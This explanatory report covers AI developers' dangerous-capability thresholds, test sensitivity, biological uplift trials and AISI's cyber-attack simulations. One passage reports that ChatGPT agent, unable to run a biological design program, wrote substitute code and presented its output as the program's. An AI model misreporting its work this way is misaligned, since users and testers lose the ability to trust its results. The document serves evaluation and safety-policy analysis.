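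Google DeepMind made its margin the same size as the interval between tests. In the worst case, a model could therefore reach the threshold just as the next test began, leaving no time to build protections. The company would then pause development or deployment, or take other steps, such as running more precise tests, to ensure no model reached the threshold without suitable protection.

By May 2025, Anthropic had replaced its fixed margin with a requirement to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available methods for improving finished models advanced surprisingly fast. If it couldn't show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold. If a model was just below the threshold, the official in charge of the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

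This puts the burden of proof on the developer. It makes sense in one respect, because a sixfold increase in compute may bring a model much closer to one dangerous ability than to another. But outsiders can check a number more easily than an argument. The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also relies on argument in its risk reports.

Under its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind may test more often, or change its alert thresholds, if progress is too fast for its safety margin. It may also change an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if it judges that the model is still far from the actual capability threshold and the risk is acceptable. This is reasonable if the original test was too easy. But a company could do the same with every new model, and the alert would then never lead to stronger safeguards. An outside reviewer should have to agree before the company changes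 an alert threshold that a model has reached.

### When tests miss a danger

The margin formula assumes that a test detects an ability whenever the model has it. Bova and colleagues modeled mathematically what happens when tests sometimes miss. They place danger on a single scale, with harder tests higher up. An AI model's true level of danger is *y*ₜ. Tests above that level never detect danger, and any test below it may miss it. The testers' estimate is the highest level that any test detects, so it can be too low but never too high.

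Let *r*(*u*) be the sensitivity of the tests at level *u*. The chance that the estimate is no higher than *y* is

*F*(*y*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *y* to *y*ₜ.

If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, the chance that every test between *y* and *y*ₜ misses is *e* raised to the power −*k*(*y*ₜ − *y*), so a large underestimate is much less likely than a small one.

Testing can then fail in two ways. The estimate may be too low on average, which Bova and colleagues call bias. With constant sensitivity, the average error settles at about 1/*k*. There may also be a lag between a model crossing a threshold and a test detecting it. In their examples, danger rises by one level per time step, the threshold is at level 5, and the scale ends at level 10.

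| Sensitivity of the tests | Average lag, if a test detects the crossing | Chance that no test detects it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 at every level | 0.5 steps | Almost zero |
| 0.5 at every level | 1.5 steps | Just under 10% |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | Just under 0.5 steps | About 10% |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 1.27 steps | About 40% |

The last row has a shorter average lag than the second only because many crossings that would have been detected late are missed. A developer that looked only at the average lag would think its tests had improved.

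Bova and colleagues advise against spending the whole testing budget on either the abilities of current models or the threshold. Testers who look only at current models will have no hard tests ready when danger rises faster than they expected. But if they test only for the threshold, they won't see models approaching it, and may take years of low model scores to mean there is nothing to worry about.

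Their formula lets us compare these choices. Suppose a team has five units of sensitivity to distribute, models are now at level 2, and the threshold is again at level 5.

| Where the team puts its effort | Average estimate when the true level is 3 | Chance of having detected the crossing by level 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All on levels 1 to 3 | 2.6 | 0% |
| All on levels 5 to 7 | 0 | 92% |
| Half on each | 2.2 | 71% |

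Splitting the effort gives the team a fairly good picture of current models and a 71% chance of detecting the crossing soon after it happens. As models improve, the team can move its lower tests to higher capability levels. Bova and colleagues add that a team that starts late has to build more tests in less time, with less evidence about where to aim them.

They also describe pressures that make testing worse over time. Competition shortens the time for testing before a release, and the hardest tests tend to suffer most. People on a tight deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm, then look for evidence that it was one. The team may seem to be doing well for a while because the tests it built with generous early funding still work at the capability levels models have reached so far.

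The figures in the tables are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the sensitivity of real dangerous-capability evaluations in this way. Real tests can also produce false alarms, for instance from memorized answers, and danger has more than one dimension. But the advice to divide the effort doesn't depend on the exact figures. A developer should also add any expected lag to its safety margin. If tests typically detect an ability three months late, the factors of 2.2 and 4.8 rise to 2.8 and 8.

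### Warning levels before the threshold

When a threshold describes a complete attack, the burden of proof can work against a cautious response. Testers need evidence about almost every step to show that a model has crossed the threshold, while a company can argue that it hasn't by pointing to one step that is missing or uncertain. Nobody can safely test the whole process of making and using a biological weapon, so at least one step will nearly always be uncertain. The company may still add safeguards, as Anthropic did in June 2026 after concluding that its Mythos 5 model fell short of the threshold for novel weapons, but it does so at its own discretion.

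A 2026 proposal would keep the final thresholds and add warning levels below them, each tied to a bottleneck, a step that usually stops people from succeeding. The developer would decide in advance which measurable result triggers a response, such as how much faster people finish a task with the model or how often an expert has to correct it. Once a model reached a warning level, the developer would have to justify not responding.

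The earlier cyberattack example shows why this could help. Attackers had a 1% chance of getting through all four stages. If a model raises their chance of passing each stage by half, the overall chance rises to about 5%, even though no single improvement looks dramatic. A developer with a warning level for each stage would notice the first improvement while the overall chance was still 1.5%.

But removing one bottleneck may not help attackers if another still stops them all. Developers would then pay for safeguards that prevent little harm, and staff might learn to ignore the warnings. The proposal also leaves experts to define the levels. A company could choose bottlenecks that its models are unlikely to remove soon, so outsiders should have a say in the choice.

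Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels, introduced in April 2026, are a partial precedent. They cover significant risks that might appear below the company's critical levels, and the company promised a proportionate response. They apply to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and to AI research and misalignment, but not yet to cyberattacks or manipulation. The company may wait until a model reaches a level to decide on specific safeguards, so a warning does not commit it to any particular response.

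Warning levels would probably work best if the early ones triggered preparation and the later ones triggered restrictions. Suppose the developer builds its safeguards after the first warning and then needs only one month to activate them. With tests every three months, the first warning still has to come when the threshold is 2.2 times the model's current ability if ability doubles every eight months, or 4.8 times if it doubles every four. The second can wait until the threshold is only 1.4 or 2 times the model's ability, respectively. The developer would spend money on preparation fairly early but would not restrict its customers until the model was much closer to the threshold.

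## Biological capabilities: thresholds reached under uncertainty

The threshold that developers have tested most thoroughly is whether a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each treated a model as if it had reached this threshold. Neither company had shown that its model could give such help, but their tests no longer gave them good reason to think it couldn't.

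### Early tests and their limits

Some of the earliest evidence came from the UK's AI Safety Institute (later renamed the AI Security Institute), which tested a series of language models on 101 microbiology questions. According to Righetti, accuracy rose from about 5% in 2021 to 60% in 2023. A 60% score on 101 questions has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the improvement. But the questions tested only knowledge, and the institute concluded that it needed to test longer tasks and study people using the models.

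In January 2024, two organizations published studies of this second kind. One was RAND, an American research organization, which published *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024). Teams of experts played malicious groups planning a hypothetical attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model (RAND, *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?*, 2024). RAND found no statistically significant difference between the two sets of teams in how viable their plans were.

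In OpenAI's study, 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered written questions about creating a biological threat. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. These increases were not statistically significant, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes them as at most a mild uplift.

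Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that nobody should consider these results conclusive, though many people took them as reassurance. RAND had only 15 groups of three people, so one unusually able group could have hidden a real effect or produced a false one. Its teams also used public versions of the models, which refused some requests. OpenAI avoided that problem by giving participants a research version with weaker safeguards, but it had trouble deciding what result would be worrying. It chose a score of 8 out of 10, and acknowledged that this number was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who did the grading. Participants in both studies didn't have to make anything, so even a large difference would not have shown whether the plans would work in practice.

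### The Virology Capabilities Test

In 2025, *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, a paper from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, introduced a harder test. The Virology Capabilities Test is meant to measure the practical troubleshooting knowledge that virologists normally acquire through years of laboratory work. It has 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test.

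The virologists' score of 22.1% looks low for questions about their own work, perhaps partly because the scoring is strict. In the version that Anthropic uses, a model gets credit for a question only if it selects every correct statement and no incorrect one. On a question with five statements, someone who judged four correctly would get nothing, and someone who guessed at random would have a 1 in 32 chance of full credit. So o3 beat the experts at a demanding task, but their score does not mean that virologists are usually wrong about virology.

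In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a study for the research organization Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) consider this test much more informative than the other common ones. The test covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that people rarely write down, but they are skeptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions. The test showed that a model could advise a virologist, but not whether a beginner could get and use the same advice.

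### Claude Opus 4 and the fivefold criterion

Anthropic began preparing its ASL-3 safeguards, which are stricter protections against misuse and theft, before it had a model that needed them. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not require them but that the company expected a future model might. Anthropic's policy required the safeguards if a model reached the threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated the safeguards under the second condition.

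The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which can show that a model is safely below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which can show that it has crossed one. The table gives the main results for the novice threshold.

| Test | Line that Anthropic used | Result for Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| People write plans, with or without the model | Up to 2.8 times the control group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more is a significant additional risk | 2.53 times |
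| The model carries out two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts allowed |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The virologists' average of 22.1% | Above the line, but so was Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| 33 questions on weapons knowledge | Better than experts on more than 80% | Better than experts on 17 |
| Four sets of questions about laboratory research | At least human level on all four | Human level or better on three |

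Read alone, one row could suggest that the model was dangerous and another that it was safe. Anthropic considered the grading of the 33 knowledge questions unreliable, and its two older models had each done slightly better on them than Claude Opus 4. Deloitte consultants with biosecurity experience also questioned the model for three days. They thought it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but still made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding.

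The plan-writing trial came closest to measuring uplift directly. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans against a list of key steps. The control group averaged 25%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure.

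The result was below the 2.8 line, so the risk was acceptable by Anthropic's own criterion. Anthropic nevertheless judged the result too close to the line to rule out the threshold, and the small size of the trial supports that judgment. The group with the model would have reached the line with a score of 70%, only 7 points above its actual score. Anthropic reported each group's average as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the uncertainty in the control group's average, its true value could be anywhere from 12% to 38%, and the uplift anywhere from 1.7 to 5.3 times, even if the other group's score were exactly right. If the 13 points instead describe how much individuals differed, the average of nine people would be uncertain by only about 4 points, but the uplift could still be anywhere from about 2.2 to 3.0 times, a range that includes values above and below 2.8.

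Ho and Berg pointed out another problem with the fivefold criterion. The control group averaged 25%, so meeting the criterion would have required a score of 125%, which was impossible unless the scale went above 100%. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would have required a score of 105% if it means a gain of 80 points. Low scores in the trial could therefore provide reassurance, but high scores might not have been able to show that a model had crossed the threshold. A ratio also depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group had averaged 15% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been an uplift of 4.2 times.

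Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time but left it under the older protections, because its uplift was 1.70 times, compared with 1.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. That decision also required judgment, because Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the long virology tasks, between the two lines. The uplift trial also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable than the finished model.

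Anthropic knew that comparing a model only with its predecessor could mislead, a problem it called a "frog-boiling effect". One of its tests for the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, used unusual questions written by SecureBio about engineering harmless organisms. SecureBio expected human experts to score about 10%. Claude Opus 4 averaged 45%, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had averaged 41%. The small increase was weak evidence that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one, but Anthropic refused to draw a strong conclusion from it because of the frog-boiling effect.

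### OpenAI's rating of ChatGPT agent

In June 2025, OpenAI executives told Axios that they expected upcoming models to reach the company's high-risk classification for biological weapons, as Fortune (2025) reported. The next month, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It was the first launch that the company treated as High for biological and chemical risks, according to Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent*.

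OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its definition of the High level. It acted as a precaution because its previous models were already close to that level and this one was somewhat better. "Considered in isolation, each recent increase in capability may appear minor," the company wrote, but together they could take a model over the threshold.

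OpenAI's test results were as mixed as Anthropic's. On 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory procedures, ChatGPT agent did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert, who scored 42%. OpenAI had previously reported 43% for o3, but o3 fell below the median expert after the company did more to exclude answers that the model could have found online. On a separate multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, every model beat the 80th-percentile expert, who scored 63%, but none reached the 80% that experts achieved by consensus.

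SecureBio also tested the model on ten very difficult questions, selected because they depended mostly on searching the literature and o3 usually got them wrong. ChatGPT agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. This suggests that web search helped, but it is weak evidence of how much. Choosing questions that o3 usually gets wrong favors almost any other model, and with only ten questions, a score of 40% is consistent with a true rate from about 12% to 74%.

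Other parts of the testing went badly. Partway through, the agent stopped running long searches and began to answer after one short burst of reasoning, and its scores on some questions fell below o3's. In another task, it failed to run a biological design program, wrote substitute code, and presented that code's output as the program's. An expert might notice the substitution, but a novice could waste weeks on the false results.

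Seven outside experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that had no safeguards. They saw the greatest potential uplift for graduate students and researchers moving into a new field, both of whom already had laboratory experience. Inexperienced users would still need practical skills and judgment. The experts thought the agent's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months and cost them thousands of dollars, so they saw the main danger as a novice with the resources and patience to keep trying.

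AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* points out that the model performed much like o3 and other earlier models on OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had released o3 without the rating. The difference need not be arbitrary, because when scores rise gradually, any threshold will separate two models that are nearly the same. The comparison with o3 is a better argument that OpenAI should have acted sooner than that it should have waited.

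The two companies acted for much the same reason under different rules. Anthropic's policy put the burden of proof on the company, so it had to add safeguards once it could no longer show that Claude Opus 4 was well below the threshold. OpenAI's framework defined the High level as an ability, and the company chose to act before it had proof that its model had that ability. OpenAI's careful wording would have let it argue, at least for a while, that the model did not qualify.

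### Epoch AI's criticism of company tests

Ho and Berg published their criticism in June 2025, between the two decisions. They examined eight developers' biological tests and found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already reached or passed expert level on most of the published sets. In one common set, models have to find errors deliberately added to a published procedure, but an attacker could look up the correct version.

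Their second complaint was that outsiders knew too little about the remaining tests to interpret them. Some details could help an attacker, but companies also left out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's trial or how much effort testers put into elicitation. Developers rarely run each other's private tests, so nobody outside knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would have done in that trial, even though it was about as capable as Claude Opus 4 in general. Published tests can cause similar confusion. Anthropic compared its models with an expert average of 22.1% in virology, while OpenAI used 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio with a human average of 40%, so their scores are not directly comparable.

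Finally, Ho and Berg noted that the tests did not cover the physical obstacles that skeptics consider most important. A model can describe a technique without giving anyone the manual skill to perform it, and a well-equipped laboratory is expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. Ho and Berg thought some skeptics overstated these obstacles, because virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other difficulties, and many people already have access to a laboratory. Settling the question would probably require trials in which people did the physical work.

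Such trials were rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with a trial of any kind, the plan-writing one. The count seems to cover only recent models, since it leaves out OpenAI's 2024 study and Meta's text-based trial for Llama 3.

Despite all this, Ho and Berg largely supported Anthropic's decision. The tests made it plausible that amateurs could make biological weapons with a model's help and did not rule it out, though they were not strong evidence for it. Anthropic later called this kind of situation a "zone of ambiguity".

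However, if developers must add safeguards whenever they cannot rule out a danger, those that test thoroughly are more likely to have to pay for them, because they are more likely to find results they cannot explain away. A developer that runs only easy tests with weak elicitation may see low scores and conclude that its model is safe. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run any biological tests. A rule that requires developers to rule out a danger therefore also has to specify how thoroughly they must test for it.

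### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public trial of the physical work. The trial resembled parts of the "gold standard" trial that Righetti, one of the paper's senior authors, had proposed in 2024. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund it. The researchers consulted the funders but gave them no authority over the design.

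The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models, and 76 to use only the internet. All participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks from June to August 2025.

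The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who graded the results did not know which group a sample came from. Unlike the people in Righetti's imagined trial, the participants did not have to buy equipment, set up a laboratory or connect all the steps into one project.

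The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which four people in the group with AI models did (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% compared with 62.5%).

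Only nine people completed the core tasks, the main outcome, so moving one success from one group to the other would have reversed the result. If the models made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group. If the models doubled the success rate, each had about a two in three chance of coming from the AI group. The table shows how often the AI group would have had four or fewer of the nine successes by luck.

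| True effect of the models on success | Chance that the AI group has four or fewer of nine successes |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Doubles it | 14% |
| Triples it | 5% |
| Quadruples it | 2% |

The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect, but only weak evidence against a doubling. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, or about 14 and 31 people. The tasks proved much harder than they expected. At the actual success rate, a trial would need roughly 320 people in each group, about four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling.

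Karnofsky's example threshold required the attacker to have a greater than 10% chance of success. Four successes among 77 people are consistent with a true rate as high as about 13%. Even that rate would not have met his threshold, because completing three separate tasks in a well-stocked laboratory is much less than making and using a weapon.

Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI assistance made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI assistance may therefore have made people anywhere from somewhat less successful to more than twice as successful, though the researchers put the chance of some improvement at 85.5%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis. *BioTIER* similarly describes the trial as finding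 no significant overall uplift while suggesting that there may be some.

The AI group also made more progress on tasks that its members did not finish. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on all but the last step of assembling DNA. The AI group also succeeded at the cell task about six days sooner on average. It might have finished more tasks if the trial had lasted longer than eight weeks, but the trial cannot show how many more.

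The participants with AI models had trouble getting useful help from them. They sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph of their work. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences or materials. People who used the models more did no better in the cell task. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, the people with AI models came to see them as less helpful, while the people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

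Purely digital tasks give a very different result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes a 2026 study in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of biology tasks. The novices with AI models beat the experts on several of these sets, but often did worse than the models alone. They were evidently not making full use of the models' abilities. Uplift could therefore rise even without a better model, if users become more skilled or the tools become easier to use.

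Participants in both Anthropic's trial and Hong's could use Claude Opus 4, though Hong's participants could also use other models. Anthropic's trial measured a 2.53-fold uplift in scores for written plans, while Hong's measured a 1.4-fold uplift in success rates for a typical laboratory task. These are different measures, but the gap is a reason to be cautious when a developer uses written plans to estimate what people could do in a laboratory.

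When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after the final session, the results described an earlier generation of models. Participants began with Anthropic's Claude 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4 series. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks, and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues warned readers not to treat their figures as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do. The trial is still useful as a baseline that would make a repeat with newer models easier to interpret.

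Developers still test newer models with written questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives Beam's results on a 279-question version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Beam's developers left out the 172 questions that require images, and they caution that the score does not apply to the full test. They also say the test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish.

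### From novices to expert teams

The question about novices had meanwhile become somewhat less important at Anthropic. The company's 2026 policy calls the threshold for helping novices CB-1 and the one for novel weapons CB-2. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system cards, records that the company considered CB-1 "likely crossed" by Claude Mythos Preview, because the model could give specific advice that saved even experts a lot of time. A year earlier, Anthropic had said only that it could no longer confidently rule out such help from Claude Opus 4.

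This stronger conclusion rested partly on experts' opinions of the model's advice, not on a new laboratory trial with novices. Expert opinion is reasonable evidence of what the model knows, but novices may still be unable to use the advice, as Hong and colleagues found. The difference had little practical effect because Anthropic already applied the stricter safeguards, and it has continued to do so with later models. It treats Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections.

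OpenAI also kept its precautionary approach when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, again stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. It later rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, but it rates each type of risk separately, so that rating is not evidence about biology.

At Anthropic, the uncertainty now concerns the higher threshold, CB-2, which covers novel weapons. In the June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

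Those two conclusions are compatible because Anthropic had changed the wording of CB-2 in late May, replacing "significantly help" with a requirement that the model be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that Anthropic described the change as a clarification, not a substantive revision. But the company published its finding on Mythos 5 about two weeks later, and "significantly uplift" is close to the language it had just replaced. The old version might still not have applied, since it required much worse damage than COVID-19. Even so, the decision would be easier to trust if Anthropic had also judged the model against the earlier wording.

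Trials with experts suggest that models are becoming useful to people who already have advanced training. In a trial Anthropic reported with Claude Mythos Preview, PhD-level biologists planned responses to difficult virology tasks. Those with AI models scored 0.64 on average, significantly higher in statistical terms than the 0.37 scored by those with only the internet. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully workable. The uplift was about 1.7 times, compared with 2.53 in the Claude Opus 4 trial, but the baseline score was higher and the tasks were different, so the lower ratio doesn't mean that the experts benefited less.

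Computer-based tests are less able to distinguish between models at this level. In 2026, SecureBio gave AI agents and human experts three tasks related to assembling viral DNA, one of which involved writing code for a laboratory robot. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the agents beat the median expert on all three. SecureBio chose the tasks to represent part of the work behind an attack, so success on them does not show that a model could replace a specialist from start to finish.

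Anthropic concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2. MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence and found that Anthropic's case depended heavily on tests with people. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Trials with people are slow, so as its models get closer to CB-2, Anthropic will have to choose between waiting for the results and deciding without them.

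## Cyber capabilities: measured growth and uneven responses

Cyber tests mostly avoid the delays of laboratory trials. A tester can simulate a company's network on a few computers, let a model attack it, and reset everything the same day. Nobody outside the test gets hurt, and success is usually obvious. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the tester hides a piece of text in a vulnerable system, and the model succeeds if it retrieves the text.

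Deciding how much ability is too much is harder for cyber capabilities than for biological ones. Few people outside specialist laboratories need help making a biological virus, but security teams everywhere look for flaws in software and check whether an attacker could use them. A model that helps criminals do this also helps the security teams trying to stop them.

### How fast cyber ability has grown

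The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), that model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if they resembled AISI's own tasks.

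In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026, it estimated that the length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing 5.9-fold a year.

Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes almost five doublings, or about 23 months at the faster rate. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview little more than six months after releasing Sonnet 4.5, and the new model completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six. AISI could not tell whether this was a new trend or a single jump, partly because its longest task takes an expert only 12 hours. When AISI removed the token limit, the models failed so rarely that it could not calculate a length.

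The 4.7-month estimate is also uncertain because experts attempted only a little over a third of the tasks under timed conditions, and AISI relied on the experts' estimates for the rest. But leaving out any single model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's tests of software engineering. Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten security experts, and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, compared with 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

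Lyptus also found that measured capability depends heavily on the token budget. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex could complete 3.1-hour tasks half the time with two million tokens, and 10.5-hour tasks half the time with ten million. At the growth rate Lyptus measured, that gain equals about ten months of progress. The same model could therefore fall above or below a capability threshold that doesn't specify a token budget.

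The faster growth also calls for a larger safety margin. In the earlier example, with tests every three months and six months of work on safeguards, the trigger level had to be 2.2 times below the threshold if ability doubled every eight months. If ability doubles every 4.7 months, the trigger level has to be 3.8 times below. A developer that chose its margin using the November estimate would have had about five months to act when it needed nine.

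### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Short tasks test one skill at a time, but an attack on a company involves many steps in sequence. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to fully controlling it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished 3 of its 10 attempts, which no model had done before. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished 6 of 10. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished. Luck could explain the improvement from 3 to 6, but the Cooling Tower result makes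 a real improvement more likely.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) helps explain the difference. Some early tests used an internal version of Mythos Preview, while the companies that received the model on April 7 got a much stronger one. AISI's first published result therefore appears to have understated the capabilities of the model those companies already had. A developer that tests each named model only once could also underestimate its capabilities.

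Sources disagree about how often GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step attack. OpenAI's system card reports 1 attempt in 10, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* cites that card but gives 2 in 10, and AISI's May post gives 3 in 10. The second figure is either a slip or comes from another round of testing. The third may describe a different version of the model, since The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* refers to "GPT-5.5-Cyber" in describing AISI's chart, although AISI's text says only GPT-5.5. Chance could also produce all three counts in repeated tests. A model with a true success rate of 20% would finish exactly once in ten attempts 27% of the time, twice 30%, and three times 20%.

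This would matter if a response depended on the exact rate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a simpler rule, under which a developer should strengthen its safeguards once a model's success rate on this simulation, with 100 million tokens per attempt, is distinguishable from zero. The rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent a single lucky run from triggering the response. But with the type of interval it specifies, one success is always enough. For 1 success in 10 attempts, the lower end of the 95% interval is about 0.3%, so any of the three counts for GPT-5.5 would trigger the response.

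Testers can also miss a dangerous model if they run only ten attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten. Testers would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success.

The simulation also differs from a real company in important ways. The model starts with access to the network, nobody tries to stop it, and it is not penalized for setting off alarms. The results show that Mythos Preview can take over a small, poorly defended network once it is inside, but AISI could not say whether it could attack a well-defended one. The results may also understate the model's abilities, because its performance was still improving at 100 million tokens.

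In December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed its next test, "Zero Energy", the hardest simulation it had designed, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the simulation, and GPT-6.2 Astra finished it in just over five hours the first time AISI used it. This simulation had no human defenders either. AISI nevertheless described the results as a lower bound on the models' capabilities, because the models had carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning to all organizations, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

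### An ability that defenders want

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations to find and fix flaws in important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 notable organizations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing, in which a company attacks its own systems to find weaknesses, in under three weeks. A rule that withheld such models from everyone would have left many of these flaws unfixed for longer.

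However, these numbers do not show that Mythos Preview was much better than earlier models at finding flaws. The program included up to $100 million in usage credits, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, had reportedly already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms.

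Epoch AI found stronger evidence of progress in exploiting known flaws. Combining about fifteen benchmarks, it estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). It might help for a threshold to distinguish between finding flaws and exploiting them, since exploiting them is more directly useful to an attacker. But defenders also need some ability to exploit flaws, because that is the surest way to show that a flaw is real.

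*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore proposes several thresholds. A model would reach the lowest by completing a multi-step attack, the next by finding vulnerabilities without human help, and the highest by breaking into well-defended systems on its own. AI systems have already passed the middle threshold for open-source software, in which one system found 203 previously unknown flaws. A developer could respond to the middle threshold by monitoring for large-scale misuse, and reserve its strictest limits for the highest.

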